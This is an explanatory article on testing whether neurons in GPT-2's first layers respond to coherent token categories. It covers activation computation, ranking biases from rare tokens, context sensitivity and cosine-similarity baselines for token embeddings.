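# Do neurons in the first layers of GPT-2 respond to coherent categories of tokens, and how can that be tested?

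## What a first-layer neuron computes and what a coherent category would be

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and predicts the next token. It is built as a stack of layers, each containing thousands of neurons. A neuron outputs one number, its activation, at every token position in a text. A common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to list the tokens on which its activation is highest. In the first layers of GPT-2, these lists often look like categories, such as drinks, country names or verbs. They can mislead, because they cover a very small part of a neuron's behaviour and don't show what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

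*Neuropsychology of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) ranks tokens by the average activation they produce in neuron 16 of layer 0, the first layer, of GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family. The ranking uses data released with OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Among the 100 highest tokens are *generates, Doesn, delet, listens, behaves, adop, interven, opens, Gets, overwhel, establishes, convin, begins, DOES, retrie* and *Takes*. Ten of these are verbs in the third person singular, and the other six are the beginnings of verbs (delete, adopt, intervene, overwhelm, convince, retrieve). They are still easy to recognise as verbs, even though Pichat and colleagues present these sixteen as examples of neighbours in the ranking that GPT-2 XL represents as unusually dissimilar, not as a random sample of the hundred.

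To call neuron 16 a verb detector is to claim more than the list shows. The neuron would also have to respond to verbs missing from the list, such as *walks* or *thinks*, and stay inactive on non-verbs such as *table*. Changing its activation would have to change the behavior of later parts of the network in some way related to verbs. How to test these claims depends on what the neuron computes.

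### From a token to an activation

Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four sizes for *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and represents each token position as a vector of 768 numbers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. Both use the same vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. The neurons are in the MLP's hidden layer, which is four times as wide as the vectors, so each layer has 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 small and 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. Layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 XL therefore hold 12,800 of its 307,200 neurons.

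When GPT-2 XL processes the token *opens* in "The shop opens at nine", it looks up the token's embedding, a vector of 1,600 numbers that is the same in every text. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, here third in the sequence. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at this position, the running vector that every attention and MLP layer reads from and adds to.

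Next, layer 0 normalises the vector by subtracting the mean of its 1,600 numbers, dividing by their standard deviation and applying a learned scale and shift. Twenty-five attention heads then read the normalised vectors of *opens* and the tokens before it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each head's output as a weighted sum. The head multiplies each vector by a matrix specific to that head, and the weights, which add up to one, express how strongly the head attends to each position. The tokens *at* and *nine* contribute nothing because they come later in the sentence. Layer 0 then adds the outputs of all the heads to the residual stream.

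After a second normalisation the MLP receives a vector **x**. Each neuron has its own input weights **w**_in, again 1,600 numbers, and a bias b. Its activation is

a = GELU(**w**_in · **x** + b), where GELU(z) = z Φ(z).

The dot product **w**_in · **x** multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when **x** points in a similar direction to the weights. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones toward zero. An input of 3 gives 2.996, 1 gives 0.84, −1 gives −0.16, and −3 gives about −0.004. Neuron 16 averages 3.41 on *retrie*, so its input there is typically about 3.41 too.

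Finally, the neuron's activation *a* scales a second vector, its output weights **w**_out, and the layer adds the result, a**w**_out, to the residual stream along with the contributions of the other 6,399 neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) explains that the input weights determine which inputs activate a neuron, and the output weights determine its effects downstream. A list of a neuron's top tokens therefore gives information only about what activates it.

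### The current token and its context

In layer 0 the input to a neuron still splits into a few readable parts. If one folds the normalisation's centring, scale and shift into adjusted weights **w**′ and an adjusted bias b′, the input becomes

(**w**′ · **e** + **w**′ · **p** + **w**′ · **c**) / s + b′,

where **e** is the token embedding, **p** the position vector, **c** the summed output of the attention heads and s the standard deviation of the residual stream at that position. The term **w**′ · **e** is one fixed number per token. Without attention, one could compute the neuron's response to all 50,257 tokens at a given position and never run a text through the model. That is why layer-0 neurons stay so close to the current token. The commonest type of neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in their survey of GPT-2 models activates approximately if and only if the current token is one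 particular word or word part, and it occurs mostly in the first two layers. They conclude that the model uses such neurons as an "extended" embedding, with room for information about single tokens that the embedding itself lacks.

The separation is already much worse in layer 1. By then the residual stream contains the output of thousands of layer-0 neurons, and a second round of attention has mixed in more of the surrounding text.

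But context also affects neurons in layer 0, through the term **w**′ · **c**, and for some neurons the effect is large. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studied the first layer of GPT-2 small, where six attention heads spread their attention over a long stretch of preceding text in a way that depends little on which tokens are there. An attention weight is the score of one position divided by the sum of the scores of all positions. For these six heads, that sum is fairly stable across texts, so Gibson could replace it with a constant measured on a single "calibration text". With the sum held constant, the heads' joint effect on a neuron is a total to which each earlier token adds or subtracts its own amount, regardless of its neighbours. These amounts can be calculated from the model's weights.

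Gibson then held the current token at *the*, placed it in the middle of the context window, and looked for the neurons most affected by the preceding text. He reports hundreds. For neuron 704, the tokens that raise the input most include *UK*, *London*, *favour*, *centre*, *behaviour* and *whilst*, and those that lower it most include *favor*, *center*, *color*, *mom* and *Texas*. The neuron separates Commonwealth from American English even though the current token is always *the*, which has the same embedding in both. Ranking tokens by average activation would hide this, because averaging over texts removes the variation that the neuron tracks. Gibson did not study GPT-2 XL, and his method does not measure how much of a typical neuron's activation comes from context. But his results show that asking which tokens activate a neuron can be the wrong question, even in layer 0.

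### What the tokens on a list can have in common

Tokens resemble one another in several ways, any of which may make a list look coherent. The examples in the table all come from Pichat and colleagues' lists for GPT-2 XL.

| Relation | What the tokens share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variants of one word | The word itself, with a different capital letter or a space in front | *vanilla, Vanilla; tobacco, Tobacco* (layer 1, neuron 113) |
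| Spelling | Letters, often the first one | *Memphis, Mick, Monroe, Munich, MG* (layer 0, neuron 0) |
| Grammar | Part of speech or inflection | *listens, behaves, opens, begins* (layer 0, neuron 16) |
| Topic | Subject matter, across parts of speech | *loud, amplify, headphones, listeners* (layer 1, neuron 3) |
| Membership of one kind | Each token names an instance of the same sort of thing | *Hungary, Croatia, Denmark, Finland* (layer 1, neuron 113) |

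GPT-2's vocabulary contains variants of the same word because of how its tokeniser builds tokens. It merges sequences of bytes that often occur together, and Radford and colleagues allowed a space to merge with the letters after it. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a common word like *on* therefore has four tokens, with and without a capital and with and without a leading space. A list of 100 top tokens may contain far fewer than 100 different words, in which case some of its coherence comes from variants of the same word.

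A neuron's label can name a kind of thing, such as drinks, or a topic, such as alcohol, and the two are easy to confuse. The list for layer 1, neuron 113 contains *whiskey*, *cocoa*, *alcohol*, *pubs*, *drinkers* and *alcoholism*. Whiskey and cocoa are drinks, while pubs and drinkers are only related to the same subject. If the label is "drinks", the neuron should respond to *lemonade*, and if it is "alcohol", to *hangover*. Both labels fit parts of the list, so deciding between them requires testing new tokens.

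The usual yardstick for relatedness ignores all these distinctions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|),

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Pichat and colleagues compute it between the token embeddings of GPT-2 XL. *Me* with and without a leading space scores 0.923, *listened* and *listen* 0.947, and the first names *Roberto* and *Juan* 0.754. The fragments *ick* and *atts* reach 0.712, nearly as much as the two names, although nothing obvious connects them. A single cosine value thus leaves open which relation produced it, or whether a person would recognise any relation there at all.

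Pichat and colleagues take their notion of a category from cognitive psychology. A category has an intension, the properties that define it, and an extension, the set of things that belong to it. A list of top tokens is then a sample from the extension, and a label is a guess at the intension. On the classical view, all members share the defining properties. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed in the 1970s that people instead judge membership by likeness to a typical example, the prototype. If a prototype has properties 1, 2, 3 and 4, one member may share 1 and 2 with it and another 3 and 4, so the two members need not have any properties in common. A low similarity between two top tokens is therefore weak evidence that they belong to different categories. Pichat and colleagues also assume that a token's average activation measures its degree of membership in the neuron's category. The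 activation formula does not imply that a high dot product always means a typical member, since a token can also score high because several unrelated components of its embedding happen to match the weights.

Besides alcohol, sweets and tobacco, neuron 113's list contains *Hungary*, *Croatia*, *Denmark*, *Switzerland* and *Finland*. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it activates for several unrelated things, as this one appears to. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, though researchers dispute how much of the mixing it explains. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Pichat and colleagues suspect that the word "polysemantic" partly reflects how humans sort things, and that spirits and European countries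 might form one category for which people have no concept. OpenAI raised the same possibility. Inspecting the list cannot rule it out, but the supposed category is useful only if someone who believes in it can predict which other tokens will activate the neuron before looking them up.

### Three claims of rising strength

People who write that a neuron "is for" verbs or drinks may mean different things. The most modest claim is that the neuron's top tokens are related to one another. Supporting this claim requires a stated way of ranking tokens, a measure of relatedness, and a comparison with randomly chosen tokens of similar frequency and type. The comparison is necessary because the score of *ick* and *atts* suggests that unrelated tokens can look fairly similar on the measure. Even a convincing result would describe only the top tokens. One hundred tokens are 0.2% of GPT-2's vocabulary,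 and the neuron may well be active on many others.

A stronger claim is that the neuron responds to the whole category and to little else. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests this by treating a label as the set of strings it refers to and requiring the neuron's activation to exceed zero for every string in the set and for no string outside it. The test therefore needs sentences that contain members of the category, including members absent from the top tokens, and sentences on which the neuron is active, whatever they contain. One neuron tested in the paper, labeled "days of the week", was active on *Wednesday* in one sentence and inactive on *Thursday* in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentions no day.

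Across 300 well-rated labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, the neuron was active on average for 64% of the test strings that its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the strings on which the neuron was active. Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, respectively, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activation. If we instead treat the neuron as a detector of the labelled category, the terms swap, and the neuron has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.64. The criterion is strict in that any activation above zero counts as a response, so a weak activation on an unrelated word counts as much as a strong one.

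Neither kind of evidence shows whether the model uses the neuron as a sign of the category. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word begins with a capital letter, or it might be used to count sentences. Its top tokens would be the same in both cases, and so would its score on any test of which strings activate it. The two cases differ in the effect of **w**_out on later layers, and to see that effect one has to change the activation, leave everything else as it was, and observe the output. Huang and colleagues run the model on prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which it normally completes correctly, but give the neuron the activation it has on another prompt, one with a different year or with no year. If the neuron carries the information about years, the answer should change to match the other prompt. A neuron that passes this kind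 of test, and also responds to nearly all members of its category and almost nothing else, can be called a category detector.

Huang and colleagues found little or no causal effect of this kind, even for neurons with highly rated labels. They sampled neurons from across GPT-2 XL, so their result doesn't settle whether neurons in layers 0 and 1 have such effects. A negative result for one neuron is also hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that respond to a single word often have near duplicates that respond to the same word. If an experiment changes only one of these neurons, the output may barely change even though the model relies on the group.

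## Collecting the tokens that activate a neuron most

Any test of a neuron's category starts from a list of tokens, and the list depends on choices that are invisible in the finished ranking. Two people can take the same neuron, rank its tokens in two reasonable ways, and end up with lists that have little in common. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a corpus. Its size determines how often each token occurs, and its subject matter determines which tokens occur at all.
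2. Cut the texts to a fixed length. If the neuron depends on words from several paragraphs earlier, short excerpts will hide this.
3. Run the model on the texts and record the neuron's activation at every token position.
4. Summarise the activations for each token, usually by their maximum or their mean. At this step one also decides whether *vanilla* and *Vanilla* count as one token or two.
5. Sort the tokens by the summary and cut the list off somewhere.

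### OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL

Pichat and colleagues took their activations from the dataset that OpenAI published in May 2023, so OpenAI had already made the choices in the first three steps. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that OpenAI used 60,000 random excerpts of the model's training data, each 64 tokens long. That makes 3.84 million token positions, or an average of 76 for each token in the vocabulary. Most tokens occur far less often, because a few very common ones make up much of any text. If GPT-2's tokens followed Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its frequency rank, the most common token would occur about 337,000 times in this corpus, and half of the tokens in the vocabulary would each occur 13 times or fewer.

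Storing the activations of all 307,200 neurons at all these positions would have required about 1.2 trillion numbers. OpenAI kept a selection for each neuron instead. Its README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists the excerpts with the highest activations, random excerpts from several quantiles of the neuron's activations, a completely random sample and some basic statistics. A separate file gives the tokens with the highest average activations and their averages. A token's average is the neuron's mean activation over all positions where the token occurs. The README gives neither the number of occurrences nor a minimum number required for a token to be listed. Someone who reads that a token averages 2.6 therefore can't tell whether it occurred twice or two thousand times without running the model again.

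The dataset's activations are also slightly wrong. In August 2023 OpenAI added a notice to the README that it had run the models with an optimised version of GELU instead of GPT-2's original one. It gives figures only for GPT-2 small, where the median difference from the correct activation is 0.009 and one activation in a thousand is off by more than 0.17. These errors are small compared with the averages of around 3 in the list for layer 0, neuron 16, but the averages within a list are close together. In Pichat and colleagues' data, about 47 of a layer-0 neuron's 100 top tokens have the same average as a neighbour in the ranking to two decimal places, so the difference between 30th and 40th place probably means nothing.

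Some neurons have no list of top-activating tokens. According to an automatically written label on Neuronpedia, a website with records of neurons in many models, all the activation values of neuron 2991 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small are zero. GELU turns any strongly negative input into almost exactly zero, so this neuron's input may have been strongly negative on every excerpt. A larger corpus might contain a token that activates it.

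### Highest activation or highest average

OpenAI ranked excerpts by their highest activation on any single token and gave the top five to GPT-4, which wrote a description of the neuron. This suited OpenAI's aim of briefly explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL, though it still called the procedure "quite compute intensive." GPT-4 received each excerpt as a list of tokens with their activations. Lee and colleagues point out that this format takes four times as many tokens as the text itself. Twenty excerpts would have needed 5,120 tokens, and most of the models that Lee and colleagues used could process only about 4,096 at once. Excerpts also preserve the words around the peak, and the neuron may depend on those words.

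Pichat and colleagues argue that five excerpts are too few to represent the variety of tokens that activate a neuron, so an explanation based on them may describe a small subcategory of what the neuron responds to. They therefore use the 100 tokens with the highest average activation. They say averages are less sensitive to context, which helps in finding the full extent of a category but is also a limitation.

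Their own lists support the objection about the number of tokens, because a short list can hide a group. For neuron 113 in layer 1, the printed tokens with averages above 2.2 are *Finland*, *Switzerland*, *Denmark*, *vanilla* and the fragment *Sard*. These alone suggest that the neuron responds to European countries, with *vanilla* as an oddity. *Whiskey* averages 2.15, *alcohol* about 1.7, *pubs* 1.5 and *drinkers* 1.41, so the alcohol group is visible only in a longer list. An even longer list would presumably reveal more groups, and there is no obvious reason to stop at 100.

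Ranking tokens by maximum activation can give a different order from ranking them by mean activation. For example, a token might occur 100 times and activate a neuron at 8 in five contexts and at 0 in the other 95, giving it a maximum of 8 and a mean of 0.4. If another token activates the neuron at 2 in every context, the first token ranks higher by maximum and the second ranks higher by mean. Both orders are valid, because the maximum measures how strongly a token can activate the neuron and the mean reflects how reliably it does so.

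But a token's maximum activation also depends on how often the token occurs. If a neuron's activations on a token are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of 100 values will be about 2.5 on average, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. A common token can therefore rank higher merely because it had more chances to produce a high value.

A peak also doesn't show which part of the excerpt caused it. *Neuron to Graph (2023)* takes the excerpts with the highest activations and removes context that doesn't affect the activation, to identify the tokens it depends on. It then creates more examples by replacing those tokens with likely substitutes from a smaller language model. OpenAI also compiled a list of neurons that are sensitive to truncation, and another of neurons that its written explanations describe well but lists of tokens do not; ranking tokens by average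 activation is unsuitable for both kinds.

Both rankings cover only the highest activations. Suppose that a neuron's 100 top tokens occur ten times each with an average activation of 2, and that the neuron averages 0.05 over the remaining 3.84 million positions. The top tokens then account for about 1% of its total activation. If weak activations affect later layers, a label based on the top tokens describes very little of what the neuron contributes. The quantile samples in OpenAI's dataset partly address this, because they can be used to check whether a pattern at the top continues at lower activations. EleutherAI, a research organisation, works on features that a second network learns from a model's activations. For each feature, it draws examples from the deciles of the activation distribution and adds twenty random ones on which the feature is inactive. *NeuronScope (2026)*, a method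 for explaining neurons with several meanings, still starts from the text segments with high activations.

### How rare tokens fill a ranking by mean

Ranking tokens by mean activation ignores how often each token occurs, although an average over two occurrences is much less reliable than an average over two thousand. As a result, the list can fill with rare tokens to which the neuron has no consistent response.

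Suppose that 10,000 tokens each occur exactly twice in a corpus and that the neuron doesn't distinguish between them. Its true mean activation on each token is 0, and its activations vary from one context to the next with a standard deviation of 1. For simplicity, assume this variation is normally distributed. The average of two occurrences then has a standard deviation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. An average above 1.41 is more than two standard deviations above zero, which has a probability of about 2.3%, so about 230 of the 10,000 tokens will have averages that high by luck.

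A top-100 list doesn't have room for all 230, and the hundred that score highest by chance average more than about 1.64. A token that occurs thousands of times and reliably activates the neuron at 1.5 would therefore be missing from the list, which could consist entirely of tokens that have no consistent effect on the neuron.

The problem remains even though real activations don't follow a normal distribution, since GELU never returns a value below about −0.17. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 in 1% of contexts, whatever the current token, and 0 otherwise. Every token then has a true mean of 0.05, but of 10,000 tokens that each occur twice, about 199 will by chance occur in at least one of those contexts and so average 2.5 or more.

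Some of the tokens in published lists may reflect this kind of error. The shorter pieces that GPT-2's tokeniser merges into a word stay in the vocabulary even when the whole word has its own token. In Gibson's study of GPT-2 small, *recognize*, *recognized* and *recogn* are each single tokens. The fragment *recogn* probably occurs mainly in British spellings. *Overwhel* and *retrie* in neuron 16's list may be rare for a similar reason. Chance alone is still a poor explanation of that list, because it would bring in fragments of every sort, not only the beginnings of verbs. More likely, the neuron does respond to these verb beginnings, but their averages are imprecise.

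The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of occurrences for each token. In the invented case with normal variation, if each token occurred five times instead of twice, about 8 of the 10,000 would average above 1.41. With ten occurrences each, the expected number is 0.04. But a minimum count also removes rare tokens that really belong to the category. For a neuron that responds to unusual place names, it might remove most of the category.

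Shrinkage keeps the rare tokens but moves their averages toward the neuron's overall mean. If a token occurs *n* times with average ā, and the mean over all tokens is *m*, its adjusted average is

(*n* ā + *k m*) / (*n* + *k*).

The constant *k* is the variance of a token's activation across contexts, divided by the variance of the true means across tokens. If the context variance is 1 and the token variance is 0.25, *k* is 4. With *m* = 0, a token that averages 1.6 over two occurrences then drops to 0.53, while one that averages 1.2 over a thousand occurrences drops only to 1.195, so the more common token ranks higher. The formula assumes that all tokens vary about equally with context, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

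One can also divide the corpus at random into two halves and make a separate list from each. It is best to keep each document within one half, because occurrences in the same document share much of their context. In the invented case, with one occurrence of each token per half, two top-100 lists would have only one token in common on average. A real response would produce a much larger overlap. The second half also gives an unbiased estimate of how strongly the neuron responds to the tokens selected in the first, since tokens selected by chance will average near 0 on new text. The comparison can't detect a peculiarity of the whole corpus, which affects both halves equally.

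A larger corpus reduces the problem. Gurnee and colleagues computed activations over 100 million tokens, 26 times as many as in OpenAI's 60,000 excerpts. At that ratio, a token that occurs twice in the smaller corpus would occur about 52 times in the larger one, and the random error of its average activation would fall by a factor of five.

### Running the whole vocabulary through layer 0

For layer 0, one can avoid sampling text by running the model on each of its 50,257 tokens separately. When the input is a single token, such as *opens*, each attention head has only one position to read and gives it a weight of 1. The MLP then receives a vector that depends only on the token, so each neuron has one fixed activation for each token. Only the first layer has to run, so covering the whole vocabulary in GPT-2 XL takes about three trillion arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics processor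 can do in seconds. The same run records the activations of all 6,400 neurons in the layer.

The ranking has no random error, so a rare token like *overwhel* gets as exact a value as a common one like *the*. One can also look at the complete distribution of a neuron's responses instead of an arbitrary top 100, and see whether the top tokens activate the neuron much more than the rest or whether activation declines gradually.

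OpenAI's release contains an even simpler version that uses only the weights. For each neuron, it lists the tokens with the most positive and most negative input weights. A token's input weight is the dot product of its embedding with the neuron's input weights, after a rescaling by the normalisation's learned factors. This is close to the term **w**′ · **e** from the formula for layer 0. It ignores the position vector, what attention adds, and the division by the standard deviation *s*. Leaving out the division affects the order of the list, because a token with a long embedding can have a large dot product that the division would have reduced.

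Running tokens one at a time has its own drawbacks. Each token is in first position, unlike most tokens in real text, and receives all the attention it would normally share with the words before it. The method also gives rare tokens the same weight as common ones. A list with many rare tokens shows what could activate the neuron, which may differ from what does activate it in ordinary text.

More importantly, a pass through the vocabulary can miss a response completely. Suppose a neuron's input is −2 by default, the token *pound* adds 2, and a British context also adds 2. Either one alone brings the input to 0, and GELU returns 0. Together they bring the input to 2, and the activation is 1.95. The pass would show nothing unusual about *pound*, even though the neuron responds only to that word in British texts.

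To find such cases, one can place each token after several different opening passages and compare the neuron's activations. This is necessary for most purposes in layer 1. Running a token alone still gives an exact activation there, but a layer-1 neuron normally receives information from the preceding text through two attention layers, and without that text its activation may bear little relation to its usual behaviour.

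### How much depends on the token

Before reading a list of top tokens, it helps to know how far the current token determines the neuron's activation at all. The variance of the activation over a corpus splits exactly into two parts:

Var(a) = Var(μ_t) + E[σ_t²].

Here μ_t is the neuron's mean activation on token *t*, and σ_t² is the variance of its activation across occurrences of that token. The first term on the right measures how much the mean activation varies between tokens. The second is the average variance across occurrences of the same token, which must come from the context, including the token's position in the text.

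Suppose a corpus has only two tokens, equally common. A neuron's activation averages 3 on the first and 1 on the second, so the variance of the means is 1. Its standard deviation is 1 on the first token and 2 on the second, so the average variance within a token is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The total variance is 3.5, and token identity accounts for 1/3.5, or 29%, of it. A list of top tokens would therefore be a poor summary of this neuron, even if the list looked coherent.

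Rare tokens distort this calculation too. If 10,000 tokens each occur twice, with true means of 0 and a total variance of 1, the token should account for none of the variance. But the observed means have a variance of 0.5, so a naive calculation attributes half of the variance to the token. To correct for this, one can estimate the context variance from the differences between occurrences of the same token, divide it by the number of occurrences, and subtract the result from the variance of the observed means. Here that gives 0.5 − 1/2 = 0.

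The answer also depends on how the tokens are weighted. Weighting by frequency describes the neuron's behaviour on running text, where commas and words like *the* dominate, while equal weighting describes its behaviour across the vocabulary. A neuron that separates a few hundred rare nouns from everything else may have a large token share under equal weighting and a small one under frequency weighting.

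The context share would probably be too low if measured on OpenAI's excerpts, because no token in them has more than 63 tokens before it. GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens at once, and some heads in its first layer spread their attention widely over them. OpenAI's list of truncation-sensitive neurons suggests that the effect is real, but a list of examples can't show how common it is.

An experiment can separate the effects of token and context more cleanly than a corpus can. The experimenter puts each of a few thousand tokens after each of a few hundred opening passages and records the neuron's activation for every combination. All tokens then occur equally often and in the same contexts. The design also isolates the variance due to particular combinations, such as *pound* in a British text, which the formula above splits between token and context. Many combinations will be nonsense, but this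 may matter less than it seems for a neuron in layer 0, because it receives only the current token and a weighted mixture of the tokens before it.

If a neuron has a high token share, a list of tokens is a reasonable description of it, so it makes sense to ask what the top tokens have in common. They may still not form a category, because a neuron could respond with perfect consistency to fifty unrelated words.

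### Ranking the tokens in the surrounding text

Where the context share is high, one needs a list of the earlier tokens that raise or lower the activation. Gibson's 2025 method for GPT-2 small produces such lists. It holds the current token at *the* and approximates what six of the first layer's attention heads add to a neuron's input by

Σ_i p_i · k(x_i).

The sum runs over the positions in the text. At position *i*, p_i is the share of attention that the position typically receives because of where it is, and k(x_i) is how much the token there contributes to this neuron. Gibson uses the model's weights and his single calibration text to compute *k* for every token in the vocabulary, then sorts the tokens by *k*.

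For each neuron, he takes the 20th largest absolute value of *k* and keeps the neuron if this exceeds a threshold, so a few odd tokens aren't enough for a neuron to qualify. He set the threshold so that at least 100 neurons would pass. The number of neurons he found therefore depends partly on that choice and isn't an estimate of how many of the layer's 3,072 neurons are sensitive to context.

The lists are often easy to interpret. Gibson describes neuron 704, which separates Commonwealth from American English, neuron 508, which responds to texts about astronomy, neuron 1710, which responds to religious texts, and neuron 1498, which responds to computer code. Neuron 300 responds to British English, so at least two neurons in the layer make much the same distinction. Neuron 704 was not active on the calibration text, so its lists can't be an accident of which passages happened to activate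 it, as they could be in any ranking from a corpus.

Gibson checked the approximation against the model. He substituted *the* at each position of a text in turn, ran the model, and measured what the six heads contributed to the neuron's input. Over 1,000 random web texts, the median correlation between the approximate and measured contributions was 0.95, and the approximation left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. The approximation does worse on texts with an unusual proportion of very common words such as *the* and *of*. On the Bible, for example, it systematically underestimates the context's contribution to neuron 1710. Gibson suggests using a calibration text from the same domain for such texts.

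These figures cover only the neuron's input from six heads when the current token is *the*. They don't show how well the method predicts the activation, which also depends on the token embedding, the position, the other heads and the bias. If those keep the total input far below zero, a neuron can receive a strong signal from British spelling and still output almost nothing on *the*. The heads may also attend differently when the current token changes, so a neuron's list for *the* may not hold for *pound*.

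## Comparing the similarity of the top tokens with chance

Testing whether a neuron's top tokens are coherent requires a score for how related they are and, as a baseline, the scores of comparable random lists. The baseline is the harder part. An average cosine similarity of 0.38 can come from a list with three clear groups or from unrelated tokens.

### Scoring a list

The simplest score is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens. A list of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, but one doesn't have to compute them one by one. If one scales each of the *n* embeddings to length 1 and adds them up to get a vector **s**, then

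mean cosine = (|**s**|² − *n*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

This works because |**s**|² contains each token's product with itself, which is 1, and each pair's cosine twice.

Pichat and colleagues instead average similarity over the 99 pairs of tokens that are next to each other in the ranking by activation. Adjacent pairs suit their question, which is whether tokens with similar activations also have similar embeddings. On average, the mean over adjacent pairs equals the mean over all pairs if a token's rank is unrelated to which other tokens it resembles. Variants of one word can break this condition, because they may have similar activations and end up side by side. For example, in an invented list of 25 unrelated words, each with four variants at neighbouring ranks, suppose that variants of the same word have a cosine of 0.92 and unrelated words 0.27. The mean is then 0.76 over adjacent pairs but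 0.29 over all pairs. It is therefore best to merge variants before scoring.

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, define a different score, semantic entropy. They apply it to the dimensions of a model's hidden states, but it works for MLP neurons too. Instead of a fixed 100 tokens, they keep every token whose mean activation exceeds a threshold, set at 70% of the 99.9th percentile of the mean activations. They compute the cosine of each pair of these tokens, weight the pair by the product of the two tokens' frequencies, and sort the cosines into bins. If p_i is the share of the total weight in bin *i*, the semantic entropy is

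H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

Semantic entropy is only informative together with the average cosine, because it measures only how widely the cosines are spread. Takahashi and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that the neuron responds to a semantically coherent set of tokens, but the cosines of unrelated tokens may also fall within a narrow range. Suppose unrelated tokens have cosines around 0.27 and related ones around 0.60, both with a standard deviation of 0.054, all tokens are equally frequent, and the bins are 0.1 wide. A random list and a list from a single tight category then both have an entropy of about 1.3 bits. A list split equally among three such categories has 2.2 bits, so it looks less coherent than the random one.

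The frequency weights can also make a few tokens dominate the result. If two tokens on a list of 100 occur 1,000 times each and the other 98 occur ten times each, the pair formed by the two common tokens accounts for 29% of the total weight.

### Choosing the embeddings

GPT-2's own embeddings are an obvious choice for neurons in layer 0, because the neurons' input weights multiply those vectors. Pichat and colleagues also used them, though their reason was to avoid judging GPT-2 XL by how another network divides up language.

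However, GPT-2's embeddings reflect spelling as well as meaning. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) compares them with embeddings trained further for a different way of generating text. In the original embeddings, a token's nearest neighbours often share some of its characters but not its meaning. After the further training, the neighbours of *write* include *print*, *produce* and *publish*. How closely neighbours are related in meaning also varies by token. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) found that tokens whose surroundings in embedding space occupy few dimensions often belong to clusters with a coherent meaning, unlike tokens whose surroundings occupy many.

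A sentence-embedding model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so its similarity scores should be closer to people's judgements of what is related. But many of GPT-2's tokens are fragments, such as *isky* or *tizerland*, and a sentence-embedding model, which has its own tokeniser, may not give them meaningful vectors. Pichat and colleagues scored their lists with three such models as a check. In all three, the highest cosine on the list for layer 0, neuron 0 is 1.00, compared with 0.92 in GPT-2 XL, where the top pair is *Me* with and without a leading space. The sentence-embedding models probably ignore the space and treat the two tokens as identical.

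The three models gave higher averages than GPT-2 XL, between 0.53 and 0.59, and a smaller spread. Pichat and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 XL's embeddings discriminate better, partly because the standard deviation of the cosines is a larger fraction of their mean (0.42 in layer 0, against 0.14 for one of the other models). But subtracting a constant from every cosine changes that fraction without changing how much the pairs differ. Subtracting 0.40 from the other model's cosines, for example, raises its fraction from 0.14 to 0.47. It seems safer to use both kinds of embedding, each with its own baseline. If only GPT-2's embeddings show a raised similarity, shared spelling is a likely explanation.

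### Why random GPT-2 tokens look similar

Even unrelated tokens in GPT-2 tend to have embeddings with a cosine well above 0, whereas two random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, computed the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings and found a mean of 0.270 in GPT-2 small and 0.309 in GPT-2 medium. The standard deviations are 0.054 and 0.047, and half of all pairs in GPT-2 small have cosines between 0.235 and 0.302. Nanda (2023), in *Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, found a mean close to 0.3 for GPT-2 small in a random sample of 5,000 tokens. In GPT-Neo, a language model of similar size, the mean was above 0.9.

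The reason is that the embeddings share a common component. Let **μ** be the average of all embeddings, and write each embedding as **μ** + **v**, where **v** is what distinguishes the token. If two tokens are unrelated, their **v** vectors are roughly perpendicular and the dot product of their embeddings is about |**μ**|². The expected cosine is therefore

b ≈ |**μ**|² / (|**μ**|² + |**v**|²).

Luisto gives the average length of a GPT-2 small embedding as 3.96. With b = 0.27, this implies that the common component has a length of about 2.1. The formula also fits GPT-Neo. Nanda found that a typical GPT-Neo token embedding has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the average embedding, and 0.95² is about 0.90.

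Training is unlikely to remove **μ**. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next token, and adding one vector to all of them changes every candidate's score by the same amount. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) points out that this doesn't affect the predictions, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

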